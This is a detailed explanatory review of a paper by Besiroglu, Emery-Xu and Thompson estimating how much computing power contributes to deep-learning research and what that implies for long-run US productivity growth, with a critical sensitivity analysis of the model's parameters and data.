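# Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson on how AI-augmented R&D could accelerate economic growth

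## What does the paper argue, and why would more capital in research raise growth?

*Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D*, by Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson, examines how deep learning could change research and economic growth. Deep learning is a family of AI methods that train many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The authors argue that research using deep learning depends more on equipment, especially computing power, than ordinary research does. This could raise growth because an economy can keep accumulating equipment faster than it can add people. They calculate that US productivity growth could roughly double if the rest of American research came to use computing as productively as image recognition research does.

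The authors posted the paper on arXiv, a preprint server, in December 2022. *Research Policy* published it in 2024 as article 105037 of volume 53, issue 7, and later studies such as *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) cite that version. Research Professional News (2024) described it as finding that AI could massively increase the efficiency of R&D. Economists had already written a good deal about AI and research, but most of it was theory. Besiroglu and colleagues added microdata on the compute and people that went into individual deep-learning models.

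### Ideas and the limits of growth

The argument starts from the observation that any number of people can use the same design at once, while a machine can serve only one user at a time. Economists call goods like designs nonrival. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this difference. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on designing a disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. To double production, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. If it had also spent twice as many hours on the design and got a drive with 50% more capacity, doubling every input would have tripled the storage it produced. Increasing ideas, labour and capital together therefore raises output more than proportionally.

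Growth theorists use an idea production function to relate the rate of new ideas to the number of researchers, their equipment (research capital) and the existing stock of ideas. If new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to A^θ, where A is the existing stock, the exponent θ measures the spillover from past ideas. A positive θ means that old discoveries help with new ones, while a negative θ means that new ideas become harder to find because the easy discoveries have already been made. At θ = 1, a constant number of researchers would raise the stock by the same percentage every year, and adding researchers would permanently raise that percentage, as in Romer's model.

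Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the prediction conflicts with the record of the industrialised economies, and modified Romer's model to fit that record. The change amounts to setting θ below 1, so the percentage growth from a given research effort shrinks as the stock of ideas expands. If θ is one half, for example, quadrupling the stock halves that growth. Growth can therefore hold steady only if research input keeps rising.

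There is good evidence that research effort has had to grow to sustain the same rate of progress. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reviews work on computer chips, whose density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010. By the end of that period, a doubling took 18 times the research effort it had in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, productivity growth held steady or fell while the number of researchers rose. Jones's rough figures imply a θ of about 0.8 for chips and about −2 for the whole economy, in a formula with researchers as the only input. So θ is very probably below 1, but how far below is unknown.

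Models with this feature are called semi-endogenous. In them, long-run growth comes from research but is limited by population growth. Theorists usually study their steady state, the long-run path on which ideas, capital and output each grow at a constant rate. This path is a benchmark, and growth in actual decades can look quite different. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more schooling, a better allocation of talent and resources, and a rising share of people in research. Jones expects the boost from these other sources to fade.

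### What earlier work on AI supplied

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked what happens to growth when machines take over some research tasks. Their answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. In one scenario, a single wave of automation leaves machines doing a larger but constant fraction of research tasks.

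- With σ below 1, researchers remain the bottleneck. The economy ends up with more ideas than it would have had, but its growth rate goes back to where it was, provided θ is below 1.
- With σ equal to 1, capital becomes permanently more important in research, and the growth rate rises for good.
- With σ above 1, capital can drive research without people, and growth explodes under fairly general conditions, even if no automation takes place.

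Besiroglu and colleagues set σ at 1, and their result depends on that choice. Aghion and colleagues treat a value below 1 as the natural case, partly because a value above 1 would make researchers unnecessary. They find that growth can still rise when σ is below 1 if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A fixed group of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing workforce. But this requires automation to continue indefinitely, so a one-off switch to deep learning would not be enough.

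Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, describe deep learning as the "invention of a method of invention", a phrase that goes back to Zvi Griliches's work on hybrid corn. Hybridisation was worth far more than any single variety because it let breeders produce many varieties, each suited to its own locality. Some inventions of this type are useful in only one field. The genetically engineered laboratory mouse, for example, transformed biomedical research but was no use in aerospace. Deep learning, on this view, could help wherever research involves classification and prediction problems.

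Cockburn and colleagues supported the view with counts of papers and patents from 1990 to 2015, which show a marked shift towards applications of learning methods after 2009. Such counts are a reasonable guide to how far a tool has spread, but they don't measure how much additional research output an additional unit of computing produces, which is the number required for a growth model.

### The model

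The economy in the paper produces a single good, Y, which people either consume or invest. It has a stock of capital K and a population L. A fraction α_k of the capital and a fraction α_l of the people work in research, and the rest make goods:

Y = ((1−α_k) K)^α (A (1−α_l) L)^(1−α)

Here α is capital's exponent in ordinary production. New ideas come from

dA/dt = B (α_k K)^β (α_l L)^γ A^θ

where B is a constant for the general efficiency of research. The capital elasticity β is the percentage rise in idea output from 1 percent more research capital, and the labour elasticity γ is the corresponding figure for researchers. People save a constant fraction s of output and capital wears out at a rate δ, so that dK/dt = sY − δK. Population grows at a constant rate n.

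The steady state takes two steps to find. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ, and with the fractions fixed, Y/K depends only on the ratio AL/K. For capital growth to stay constant, this ratio must stay constant too. Capital must therefore grow as fast as ideas and population combined. Writing g for the growth rate of ideas and g_K for that of capital,

g_K = g + n

Next, divide the idea production function by A. The growth rate g then equals a constant times K^β L^γ A^(θ−1), and it stays constant only if the growth of K and L exactly offsets the drag from A:

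β g_K + γ n = (1−θ) g

Putting the first result into the second gives β(g + n) + γn = (1−θ)g, and collecting terms gives

g = (β+γ) n / (1−β−θ)

Output grows at g + n, as capital does, so output per person grows at g.

This formula does not include the saving rate, the fractions of capital and labour in research, or the efficiency constant B. A country that saves more, or that doubles the number of computers in its laboratories once, will have more ideas and higher incomes, but its growth will settle back to the old rate. A tool that makes every researcher 20 percent more productive and changes nothing else has the same effect. The summary in Research Professional News stresses efficiency and so leaves out the part of the argument that bears on long-run growth. For long-run growth to rise, β, which measures how strongly idea output responds to capital, has to change.

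### Why a higher β speeds growth up

The paper shows formally, in Proposition 1, that the steady-state growth rates of ideas and of the economy both rise permanently if β rises, γ falls by no more than β rises, and β + θ stays below 1. This follows from the formula because the numerator does not fall and the denominator shrinks.

The condition on γ can hold even when machines replace researchers outright. In the task models that Aghion and colleagues build on, when σ is 1, capital's exponent is the fraction of tasks that capital performs, so automating a task raises capital's exponent by as much as it lowers labour's. The condition is also stricter than necessary. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, growth still rises as long as γ falls by less than (1−θ+γ)/(1−β−θ) times the rise in β, and this ratio always exceeds 1.

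For example, if θ is 0.5, γ is 0.4, β is 0.1 and the population grows 1 percent a year, ideas grow at 1.25 percent a year. If β rises to 0.2 and γ stays at 0.4, ideas grow at 2 percent. If γ also falls to 0.3, the rate is still about 1.7 percent. γ would have to fall to 0.175 to cancel the gain from the higher β.

The model contains a feedback loop between ideas and capital. Ideas raise output, people save part of the extra output and turn it into capital, part of that capital goes into research, and research produces more ideas. Population has no such loop, because the model takes its growth rate, n, as given. An extra percentage point of idea growth adds a point to capital growth, which in turn adds β/(1−θ) of a point to idea growth, and the cycle repeats. In the example, each round adds 20 percent as much idea growth as the one before when β is 0.1, and 40 percent when β is 0.2. If capital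 grew only as fast as the population, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 would lift growth from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. With the loop, growth rises from 1.25 percent to 2 percent, so most of the acceleration comes from the feedback.

The rounds die away only if β/(1−θ) is below 1, or equivalently if β + θ is below 1. Above that limit, no steady state exists, and Aghion and colleagues show that an economy of this type reaches infinite output in finite time, even though people still do some of the research. Readers need not take this result literally, but it shows how much the model's behavior depends on the condition. Besiroglu and colleagues assume that β + θ is below 1.

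In the model, a constant fraction of capital, α_k, goes to research, so laboratories do not draw machines away from the rest of the economy when machines become more useful to them. Research capital grows faster only because all capital does. This mechanism is slow because the economy has to save and build up capital to reach the higher growth rate. The model also has only one kind of capital, which always costs the same amount of output, so any future fall in the price of computing would add to the effect described here.

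### From elasticities to spending

National statistics do not record β or γ. They do record what laboratories spend, and the authors connect the two by assuming a competitive research sector, in which each input earns what its last unit contributes. One more unit of research capital raises idea output by β times dA/dt, divided by the amount of research capital in use. Multiply by that amount, and the total payment to capital comes to β times dA/dt, valued at the price of an idea. By the same reasoning researchers receive γ times dA/dt. The capital share of research spending is therefore

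β/(β+γ)

The ratio holds even without the assumption of competition. A laboratory that takes wages and equipment prices as given and minimizes its costs will divide its budget in this way even if it sells its ideas as a monopolist. This matters because Romer showed that firms selling at marginal cost could never recover the expense of a design, so competition may seem an odd assumption here. A more awkward assumption is that the fraction α_k is fixed, since laboratories that respond to a higher β by buying more equipment would raise it. That shift would add to the stock of ideas along the way but leave the long-run growth rate unchanged, because α_k is absent from the growth formula.

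Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson use this ratio to compare deep learning with existing research. Capital's share is generally below 20 percent in US science and engineering, whereas their estimates from computer vision imply 29 to 44 percent. To calculate growth from the capital share, they also need values for γ and θ, because the same share can produce different growth rates. A β of 0.1 with a γ of 0.4 gives a capital share of 20 percent, and so does a β of 0.05 with a γ of 0.2. With θ at 0.5 and population growth at 1 percent, the first pair yields growth of 1.25 percent and the second less than 0.6 percent.

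## How did the authors measure what compute contributes to deep-learning research?

To estimate β and γ, researchers need to measure how far each project advanced the technology, how much capital it used and how much its researchers contributed. Good data on these are scarce. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that often no available measure of research input explains progress significantly better than leaving research input out. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for better data in computer vision, where researchers test their models on public benchmarks and often describe the hardware they used. The estimates below come from the preprint, not the journal version.

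### The models and their compute

The dataset covers vision models published between 2012 and 2021. The total is 151 in the preprint's main text and 148 in an appendix, and the regressions use 136. Of those 136, 96 are image classifiers tested on ImageNet, where a model assigns each picture to one of 1,000 classes after training on about 1.28 million labelled examples. The other 40 are object detectors tested on MS COCO, a set of 328,000 images containing 2.5 million labelled objects. The authors began with 46 publications taken from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) and added more from arXiv and Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. They used the best-performing model from each publication.

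They estimated training compute in two ways. The first counts arithmetic operations. Each training step runs an example forward through the network and then passes the error backward to adjust the weights, which together take about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. Multiplying the operations per step by the number of steps gives the total. The second method multiplies the number of processors by the training time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reach, typically about 30 percent. For example, eight processors, each with a peak of 10 trillion operations per second, would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations in ten days. The authors averaged the two estimates to reduce error.

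This evidence comes from an earlier period of AI. According to Thompson and colleagues, the 2012 model AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five or six days, and a leading ImageNet model of 2019 used about 1,000 specialized chips for six days. They estimated that matching the best ImageNet result of the time would cost around a million dollars. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The β in the vision data therefore describes research on a far smaller scale than at today's leading laboratories.

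### From accuracy to technology

In the growth model the stock of ideas, A, can grow without limit, but accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. Besiroglu and colleagues connect the two with a logistic curve, where P is accuracy:

P = A/(1+A)

Turned around, this gives A = P/(1−P), which is the odds of a correct answer. A model that is right 80 percent of the time has an A of 4. Progress from a baseline accuracy P₀ to a new accuracy P is then the change in the logarithm of A:

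progress = log(P/P₀) + log((1−P₀)/(1−P))

The first term is the proportional gain in accuracy and the second is the proportional cut in error, both in logs. Suppose accuracy rises from 80 to 85 percent, so error falls from 20 to 15 percent. The first term is log(0.85/0.80), or about 0.06, and the second is log(0.20/0.15), or about 0.29. Total progress is 0.35, and A rises from 4 to about 5.7. A five-point gain counts as more progress when accuracy is already high. Going from 90 to 95 percent halves the error and gives total progress of 0.75.

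The study measures a paper's contribution by how far its model outperformed a baseline, the median performance of the models that researchers were using for comparison at the time. The regression uses the logarithm of this improvement, so it can't include models that only matched the baseline or fell short of it. If there were any such models, the estimates describe only successful projects.

The authors justify the logistic curve by saying that the hardest parts of a problem are making some initial headway and then perfecting the solution. They also show that the curve implies a power law between compute and error, which is what studies of scaling in machine learning have found. The curve is still a choice, because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, it may be unclear whether a measured series, its logarithm or its exponential is the best stand-in for technology. If true technology were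 A squared, for example, β and γ would stay the same, but every progress figure would double and 1−θ would halve. A value of θ from another field may therefore not suit technology measured in this way. Other changes of scale, such as counting only the cut in error, would alter β and γ too.

Some of this progress may not consist of new ideas. A team that enlarges a published design and trains it with ten times the compute will usually get a better score, and the formula counts the improvement as new technology. That is partly fair, since anyone can copy a trained model, but the team may have discovered very little. Studies of software progress often use a different approach, described by Erdil and colleagues, which fixes a level of performance and measures how much less compute is needed to reach it each year. By that measure, a better score from a bigger training run isn't progress. The regressions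 control for models that reimplement earlier work, which deals with the most obvious cases, but β probably still combines the value of compute for finding ideas with its value for carrying them out at a larger scale.

### One number for a research team

Compute has a natural unit, but researchers' human capital is harder to measure. A head count would miss differences in skill, and citation records provide little information about early-career researchers, who are important in a young field. The authors therefore trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to produce an index of each team's human capital.

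The network's inputs include the authors' publications, citations and h-indices (an h-index of 10 means ten papers with at least ten citations each) over several years, as well as their institutions and those institutions' rankings and grant funding. This information passes through a stack of large layers and then through a single unit, which compresses it into one number, the index S. Separate linear equations use S and the publication date to predict how many citations the paper will receive and how prestigious its journal or conference will be. Training adjusts the network to improve these predictions.

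Besiroglu and colleagues tested the index on 4,081 papers held out of training. It explained more than 55 percent of the variation in each outcome, roughly four to five times as much as the h-index, earlier citations or the number of earlier publications. That comparison is uneven because the network uses much more information, so they also gave the same inputs to lasso regression, a linear method that discards unhelpful variables. The network's mean squared errors were at least 40 percent lower. The index also predicted outcomes well for papers by junior researchers, where most of the usual measures had almost no predictive power.

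These are good results for predicting citations, but citations are not research input. The authors acknowledge that it is unclear how citations and journal quality relate to scientific merit. Using grants and institutional rankings is also a problem because wealthy institutions tend to have more computers as well as better-known researchers, so the index may partly measure capital. If so, the regression could attribute to researchers the effect of equipment missing from the compute data, which would make γ too high and the capital share too low. This is an inference from the list of inputs, and the preprint does not test it.

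### The estimates

The regression combines the three measurements:

log(progress) = year effect + β log C + γ log S + controls + error

Here C is training compute. The controls record whether a model used extra training data and whether it reimplemented earlier work. The year effect absorbs whatever is common to models from the same year, including the existing stock of ideas, so the regression gives no estimate of θ. The regression tests whether, among models published in the same year, those with more compute beat the baseline by a larger margin.

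The year effects matter because algorithms were improving while compute grew. In a simple model of ImageNet results, Thompson and colleagues found that three years of better algorithms improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. Without year effects, a regression could easily attribute some of the gains from better algorithms to compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated six versions, with and without a time trend. The capital share in each row is β/(β+γ).

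| Models | Time trend | β (standard error) | γ (standard error) | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 96 | no | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.246 (0.086) | 31% |
| ImageNet, 96 | yes | 0.140 (0.029) | 0.350 (0.085) | 29% |
| MS COCO, 40 | no | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.352 (0.165) | 41% |
| MS COCO, 40 | yes | 0.253 (0.090) | 0.319 (0.158) | 44% |
| Pooled, 136 | no | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.278 (0.088) | 34% |
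| Pooled, 136 | yes | 0.176 (0.017) | 0.298 (0.076) | 37% |

A β of 0.145 means that ten times more compute goes with about 40 percent more progress. With ten times the compute, the team whose model improved on its baseline from 80 to 85 percent would have reached about 86.7 percent. Returns to compute are therefore clearly positive but diminish quickly.

The evidence that β is above zero is strong, especially for ImageNet and the pooled data. The capital share is less certain because it also depends on γ, which has much wider error margins. The authors resampled the data 10,000 times and found that the share was significantly above 15 percent in all six versions. That threshold is lower than the 20 percent they give as the rough upper limit for US science and engineering. The shares are also hypothetical, whereas the figures for US science record actual spending.

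The authors prefer the pooled estimates, which use the most data, and report that a likelihood ratio test favours pooling. That result is puzzling given their log-likelihoods, which are higher when a model fits better. Without a trend, the two separate models have a combined log-likelihood of about −92, against −107 for the pooled model. Separate models always fit at least as well because they have more parameters, but this gap looks large for so few extra parameters. The gap need not come from β or γ, because the two tasks could differ in other ways, such as how noisy the results are. The authors found no significant difference between the capital shares of the two tasks.

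### Checks on the estimates

The authors checked whether the results depended on a few unusual models by repeating the regressions with some models left out. For object detection, they tried all 9,880 ways of dropping three of the 40 models. For ImageNet and the pooled data, they dropped five models at random, a million times each. Most estimates stayed close to their original values. The object detection check is more demanding because it includes the three models whose removal would change the estimates most. A million random draws cover only 1.6 percent of the possible choices for ImageNet and 0.3 percent for the pooled data, so they could miss the five models whose removal would have the largest effect.

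The authors also grouped models into periods of 6, 12 and 18 months. Shorter periods give a fairer comparison between contemporaries but leave fewer models in each group. Across all versions, the estimates imply capital shares between 28 and 46 percent, so the broad finding does not depend on the choice of period. The 12-month results should match the main pooled estimates, which also use yearly periods, but they differ slightly. β is 0.132 instead of 0.145 without a trend, and 0.142 instead of 0.176 with one. The capital share stays at about 35 percent in both cases because γ is also lower. The difference in β matters more for the growth calculation, which uses β directly.

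Finally, the authors checked whether the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, as the growth model assumes. If σ were lower, the capital share would be below β/(β+γ). They added the squared difference between log S and log C to the regression, where its coefficient would be zero if σ were exactly 1. Their resampled estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1 and are slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

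This supports the assumption, but perhaps less firmly than the tight clustering suggests. The added term comes from an approximation that is accurate only when σ is near 1, so the method is better suited to detecting small departures from 1 than to measuring large ones. The result also depends on the scale of the human-capital index. Replacing S with its square, for example, would change the squared-difference term and could change the estimate of σ.

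### Errors in the measurements

The compute figures cover only the final training run of each model. Researchers usually do many trial runs first to choose settings and test ideas, and these are surely part of the capital that goes into research. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the omission does not distort their results if the final run is a constant fraction of the total. If the fraction varies, they argue, it adds noise that lowers their estimate of β, so the true role of compute would be larger than they estimate.

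Later evidence from AI companies suggests that the fraction of research compute used for final training runs is small but varies. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs made up 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. These estimates have wide error margins, cover three companies rather than vision papers, and measure dollars instead of operations. Still, the largest share is only a little over twice the smallest, while compute in the ImageNet data spans four orders of magnitude. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson rely on that range to play down errors in their compute estimates. But their regression compares models from the same year, and because compute was growing rapidly, the range within a year must be narrower.

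Their reply also omits the possibility that the fraction changes systematically with project size. If bigger projects do proportionally more experimentation, final-run compute understates how much extra compute they used, and the estimate of β is too high. For instance, if total compute rose by about 12 percent whenever final-run compute rose by 10 percent, a β of 0.145 would fall to about 0.12. The authors say they do not know whether larger runs involve relatively more trial compute.

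Thompson and colleagues examined 1,058 papers across several areas of deep learning and found that many gave no details of their computing requirements. Besiroglu and colleagues accept that the papers that do report compute may be unusual. Such papers probably use more compute, and teams paying for large runs have good reason to use it efficiently, so the sample could overstate the returns to compute. They expect the bias to be small, partly because leading conferences require or encourage authors to report their hardware, and partly because their two ways of estimating compute let them include more papers. They add that the skill needed to run hardware efficiently would also show up in the human-capital index, raising γ along with β.

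The point about conferences is rather weak. The checklist they cite as an example is from 2021, the last year of the data, and Thompson and colleagues were still complaining in 2020 that few papers outside image classification gave enough information to count operations. The two estimation methods are a better answer, since papers more often describe their hardware. But neither method works for papers that leave out both kinds of information.

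The human-capital index raises a more basic problem. The authors note that it has no natural unit, so its size is hard to interpret. Multiplying the index by a constant would not affect the results, because the year effects would absorb the difference, but raising it to a power would change γ. The preprint does not work out the consequence, but it follows from the regression. If the proper measure of research input were the square of the index, γ would be half as large, and the pooled capital share without a trend would rise from 34 to 51 percent. If it were the square root, γ would double and the share would fall to 21 percent, close to the upper limit for ordinary science. The regression would fit equally well in all three cases, so these data can't show which is right. The growth model needs the effect of having more researchers, but nothing in the network's training ensures that a team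 with twice as much research labour gets an index twice as high.

Noise in the index could also distort the capital share. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, show in a basic example that treating a machine-learned variable as ordinary data biases its estimated effect towards zero. The usual confidence interval has about the right width but is centred on the wrong value, so the reported standard error does not reflect the bias. They do not discuss the vision estimates, but the same reasoning implies that noise in S, if it is unrelated to a team's true human capital, would make the estimate of γ too low and the capital share too high. If noise accounted for 30 percent of the variation in log S that the regression uses, the true γ would be about 0.40 instead of 0.278, and the share would be 27 percent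 with β unchanged.

Besiroglu and colleagues apply this reasoning to compute, where noise makes β too low, and conclude that their results may be underestimates. They do not apply it to human capital, which is probably harder to measure. With noise in both measurements, the estimated capital share could be too high or too low.

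## How does the paper reach a doubling of productivity growth, and what does that figure depend on?

The growth formula depends on β, γ, θ and the rate of population growth, n. Besiroglu and colleagues set γ at 0.4 and θ at 0.5, values they describe as consistent with earlier studies. They take only the capital share from the vision data and choose β to match it, rather than using their vision estimates of β and γ directly.

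### From a capital share to a growth rate

If c is the capital share, rearranging c = β/(β+γ) gives

β = γc/(1−c)

The pooled vision estimates without a time trend imply a share of 34.3 percent. With γ at 0.4, β is therefore 0.4 × 0.343/0.657, or about 0.209. Putting this into the growth formula gives

g = (0.209 + 0.4)n / (1 − 0.209 − 0.5) = 2.09n

The authors do not state n alongside their projections, but a value of 1 percent reproduces all of them.

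| Vision estimates | Capital share | Implied β | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no trend | 31% | 0.18 | 1.8% |
| ImageNet, trend | 29% | 0.16 | 1.6% |
| MS COCO, no trend | 41% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| MS COCO, trend | 44% | 0.32 | 3.9% |
| Pooled, no trend | 34% | 0.21 | 2.1% |
| Pooled, trend | 37% | 0.24 | 2.4% |

The headline result comes from the pooled rows, in which US productivity would grow 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year. That would be 1.7 to 2 times the 1.2 percent average from 1948 to 2021, and 2.6 to 3 times the 0.8 percent average since 2000.

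Growth is very sensitive to the capital share. The paper's estimates of that share from different time periods range from 28 to 46 percent, which gives growth of 1.6 to 4.4 percent. With a share of 15 percent, which all the paper's estimates significantly exceed, growth would be only 1.1 percent. With a share of 56 percent, there would be no steady state.

### What the historical comparison measures

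The historical figures measure growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. The model's g is the growth rate of ideas, which multiply labour but not capital in the paper's production function, so g adds only (1−α)g to total factor productivity growth. With α at one third, a common value, the projected 2.1 to 2.4 percent becomes 1.4 to 1.6 percent, which is between a sixth and a third faster than the post-war average and well short of double.

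Comparing two growth rates from the same model avoids this problem. In the paper's data, research in US science and engineering has a capital share of about 6 percent, for which the formula gives growth of 0.9 percent. Replacing that share with the pooled vision shares multiplies growth by 2.3 to 2.7, whichever productivity measure one uses. The value of n doesn't affect this ratio either, because it multiplies both growth rates.

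The preprint gives a range of 0.5 to 1.3 percent for the model's growth at current capital shares. The 1.3 percent figure matches a capital share of 20 percent. The 0.5 percent figure is hard to explain, because with these parameters the formula gives 0.8 percent even if capital contributes nothing to research.

Halving n to 0.5 percent would halve every absolute growth rate in the table. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses a similar growth model, puts population growth at around 1 percent and declining. It also puts growth in the number of effective researchers at up to 4 percent a year, but that rate can't continue indefinitely if population growth is much slower.

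### Does deep learning add to researchers or replace them?

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson keep γ at 0.4 while β rises, which assumes that compute becomes more useful without researchers becoming any less important. Total returns to research inputs, β+γ, then rise from about 0.43 to between 0.61 and 0.64. Doubling both researchers and their equipment would then raise idea output by 52 to 55 percent, up from about 34 percent.

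The paper does not report results under other assumptions, but they are easy to calculate from its formula. The rows below all use θ = 0.5 and n = 1 percent.

| Case | β | γ | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current research, 6% capital share | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.9% |
| Authors' projection, γ unchanged | 0.21–0.24 | 0.40 | 2.1–2.4% |
| Pooled vision estimates used directly | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 1.2–1.5% |
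| Capital share rises, β+γ unchanged | 0.15–0.16 | 0.27–0.28 | 1.2% |

In the last row, labour's elasticity falls by as much as capital's rises, as in the task models where machines take over work from researchers. Growth still rises, as the paper's proposition implies, but only by a little over a third. Much of the projected doubling therefore depends on total returns rising. The vision estimates don't clearly support such a rise, because those made without a trend add up to 0.42, almost exactly the total for current research.

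There is still a good case for the paper's approach. The sizes of β and γ depend on how benchmark progress is measured, but their ratio is less sensitive to this. If the measured improvement were the square root of the true one, both estimated elasticities would be half their true values, but the capital share would be exactly right. On this view, the 0.42 total reflects the measuring scale as much as the research, so borrowing γ from elsewhere is reasonable.

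It is difficult to choose a value of γ from the literature. Estimates in the paper's literature table range from 0.10 to 0.85, and seven of the eleven rows lie entirely below 0.4. Several of the older studies, such as those by Hall, Griliches and Hausman, relate patents to firms' R&D spending. That spending pays for equipment as well as people, so their estimates are arguably closer to β+γ than to γ alone. A γ of 0.2 would give growth of 0.44 percent at the current capital share and about 0.8 percent after the change, which is still nearly a doubling but a gain of less than half a percentage point.

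More recent evidence gives some support to the figure of 0.4. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of about 0.4 for labour in work on the chess engine Stockfish. It multiplies this by 0.35 to convert returns to labour into returns to spending, which gives 0.14. Stockfish had by far the best data of the cases Erdil and colleagues studied, but it is only one piece of software. *GATE* also relies on the estimate only weakly.

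### How much past ideas help

The value of θ is even harder to settle. Estimates in the studies the authors collected run from 0.02 to 1.44. With the pooled capital shares and γ at 0.4, a steady state exists only if θ is below about 0.79, or 0.76 if the regression includes a trend. Three of the five rows that report θ give only values above both limits, and the other two give ranges that extend past them. Setting θ to 0.5 is cautious in that it keeps the model well away from explosive growth.

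Evidence from the whole economy points the other way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws on estimates by Bloom and colleagues that correspond to a θ of −2.1, or −1.4 after allowing for researchers duplicating each other's work. Those values go with a γ of 1 and 0.75 respectively, so they can't be used directly in a model where γ is 0.4, but the underlying data can be used to calculate a θ that fits. If the number of researchers grew by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.25 percent, a γ of 0.4 implies a θ of roughly −0.3 to 0.1. The upper end applies if ideas multiply only labour, as in the paper's production function.

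The next table varies θ, with n still at 1 percent and the capital share rising from 6 to 34 percent.

| θ | Growth now | After, γ unchanged | After, β+γ unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 0.37% |
| 0 | 0.44% | 0.77% | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 0.90% | 2.09% | 1.20% |
| 0.7 | 1.55% | 6.66% | 2.76% |
| 0.8 | 2.44% | no steady state | 7.86% |

At θ = 0, the paper's method still gives an increase in growth of about three quarters, but that is only a third of a percentage point. If total returns stay the same, the increase is 14 percent, because the feedback between ideas and capital is much weaker when past ideas give less help to new research. With θ near zero, a higher capital share does little for growth unless total returns also rise.

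These low starting rates are consistent with the faster growth of the past because, according to Jones, most of that growth came from temporary gains that the steady state leaves out.

### How long would the change take?

A steady state has no date attached. The paper's equations do show how fast growth approaches it, although the authors do not calculate this. Suppose capital always grew as fast as ideas and population combined. Near the steady state, the gap between actual and long-run growth would then close at a rate of

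(β+γ)n

The remaining gap closes by about 0.6 percent per year, so closing half of it would take more than a century. The approach would be even slower in practice because capital takes time to catch up.

If all research switched to deep learning tomorrow, with no immediate change in the output of ideas, growth would start at 0.9 percent. It would reach at most 1.05 percent after 50 years and about 1.2 percent after 100. The 2.1 percent projection is therefore a poor guide to the next few decades if only the gradual build-up of capital raises growth.

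Adopting deep learning could also raise research output straight away, and this might matter more within a human lifetime. An immediate 50 percent increase in idea output would lift growth from 0.9 to about 1.35 percent. But the model can't predict the size of such a jump, because raising the exponent on capital changes the level of idea output by an amount that depends on the units in which capital is measured. Counting capital in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would make the jump about 3.5 times as large, unless the efficiency constant B changed to compensate.

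Research fields would also not all switch to deep learning at once. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson note that slower diffusion would lengthen the transition, and that good data on how fast deep learning is spreading through research are lacking. They add that the economy-wide gain would be smaller if current AI techniques cannot help some fields.

### How much capital does research use now?

The size of the gain also depends on the starting share of R&D spending that goes to equipment and software. The authors use a National Science Foundation survey of universities to calculate this share of total direct R&D spending. In 2020 it was about 4 percent for all academic research and 6 percent for science and engineering. The share is 14 percent in chemistry and 15 percent in physics and materials science. Across fields, the authors give a range of 3 to 20 percent.

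This measure leaves out some capital, such as laboratory buildings. According to the *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire*, the survey counts equipment that universities buy from research project accounts but excludes the construction and renovation of research facilities.

Its denominator also includes costs that are neither equipment nor labour. In 2024, pay made up only 44 percent of all academic R&D spending, according to *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which runs the survey. Much of the remainder went on indirect costs, payments to partner institutions and other direct costs. The vision estimates include only compute and researchers, so a closer match is equipment and software as a share of spending on equipment, software and pay, which is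 7 percent.

Universities also do a small part of American research. Companies performed about $692 billion of R&D in 2022, roughly seven times the academic total. Labour costs, including stock-based pay and temporary staff, were 68 percent of this, according to the NCSES table *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Depreciation, leases and equipment charged as an expense were about 6 percent, and materials, services and other costs were the rest. Labour's share was 69 percent in the NCSES figures for 2021.

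*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates from the National Science Foundation data that labour makes up about 70 percent of R&D spending. It assigns the remaining 30 percent to physical labour and physical capital together. Treating that whole 30 percent as capital would considerably shrink the effect of deep learning. With γ at 0.4, a starting capital share of 30 percent gives growth of 1.7 percent, so reaching the pooled vision shares would raise growth by only 20 to 39 percent. If total returns stayed the same, the gain would be 8 to 14 percent.

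But 30 percent is too high for this purpose, because it includes chemicals, outside services and many other costs besides equipment. Comparing only companies' equipment and labour costs gives a capital share of about 9 percent. NCSES defines R&D expense to include depreciation, so the business survey spreads the cost of a machine over its life, while the university survey records its purchase. The 9 percent figure is probably too low, since depreciation measures the wearing out of assets and omits the return that investors expect on them.

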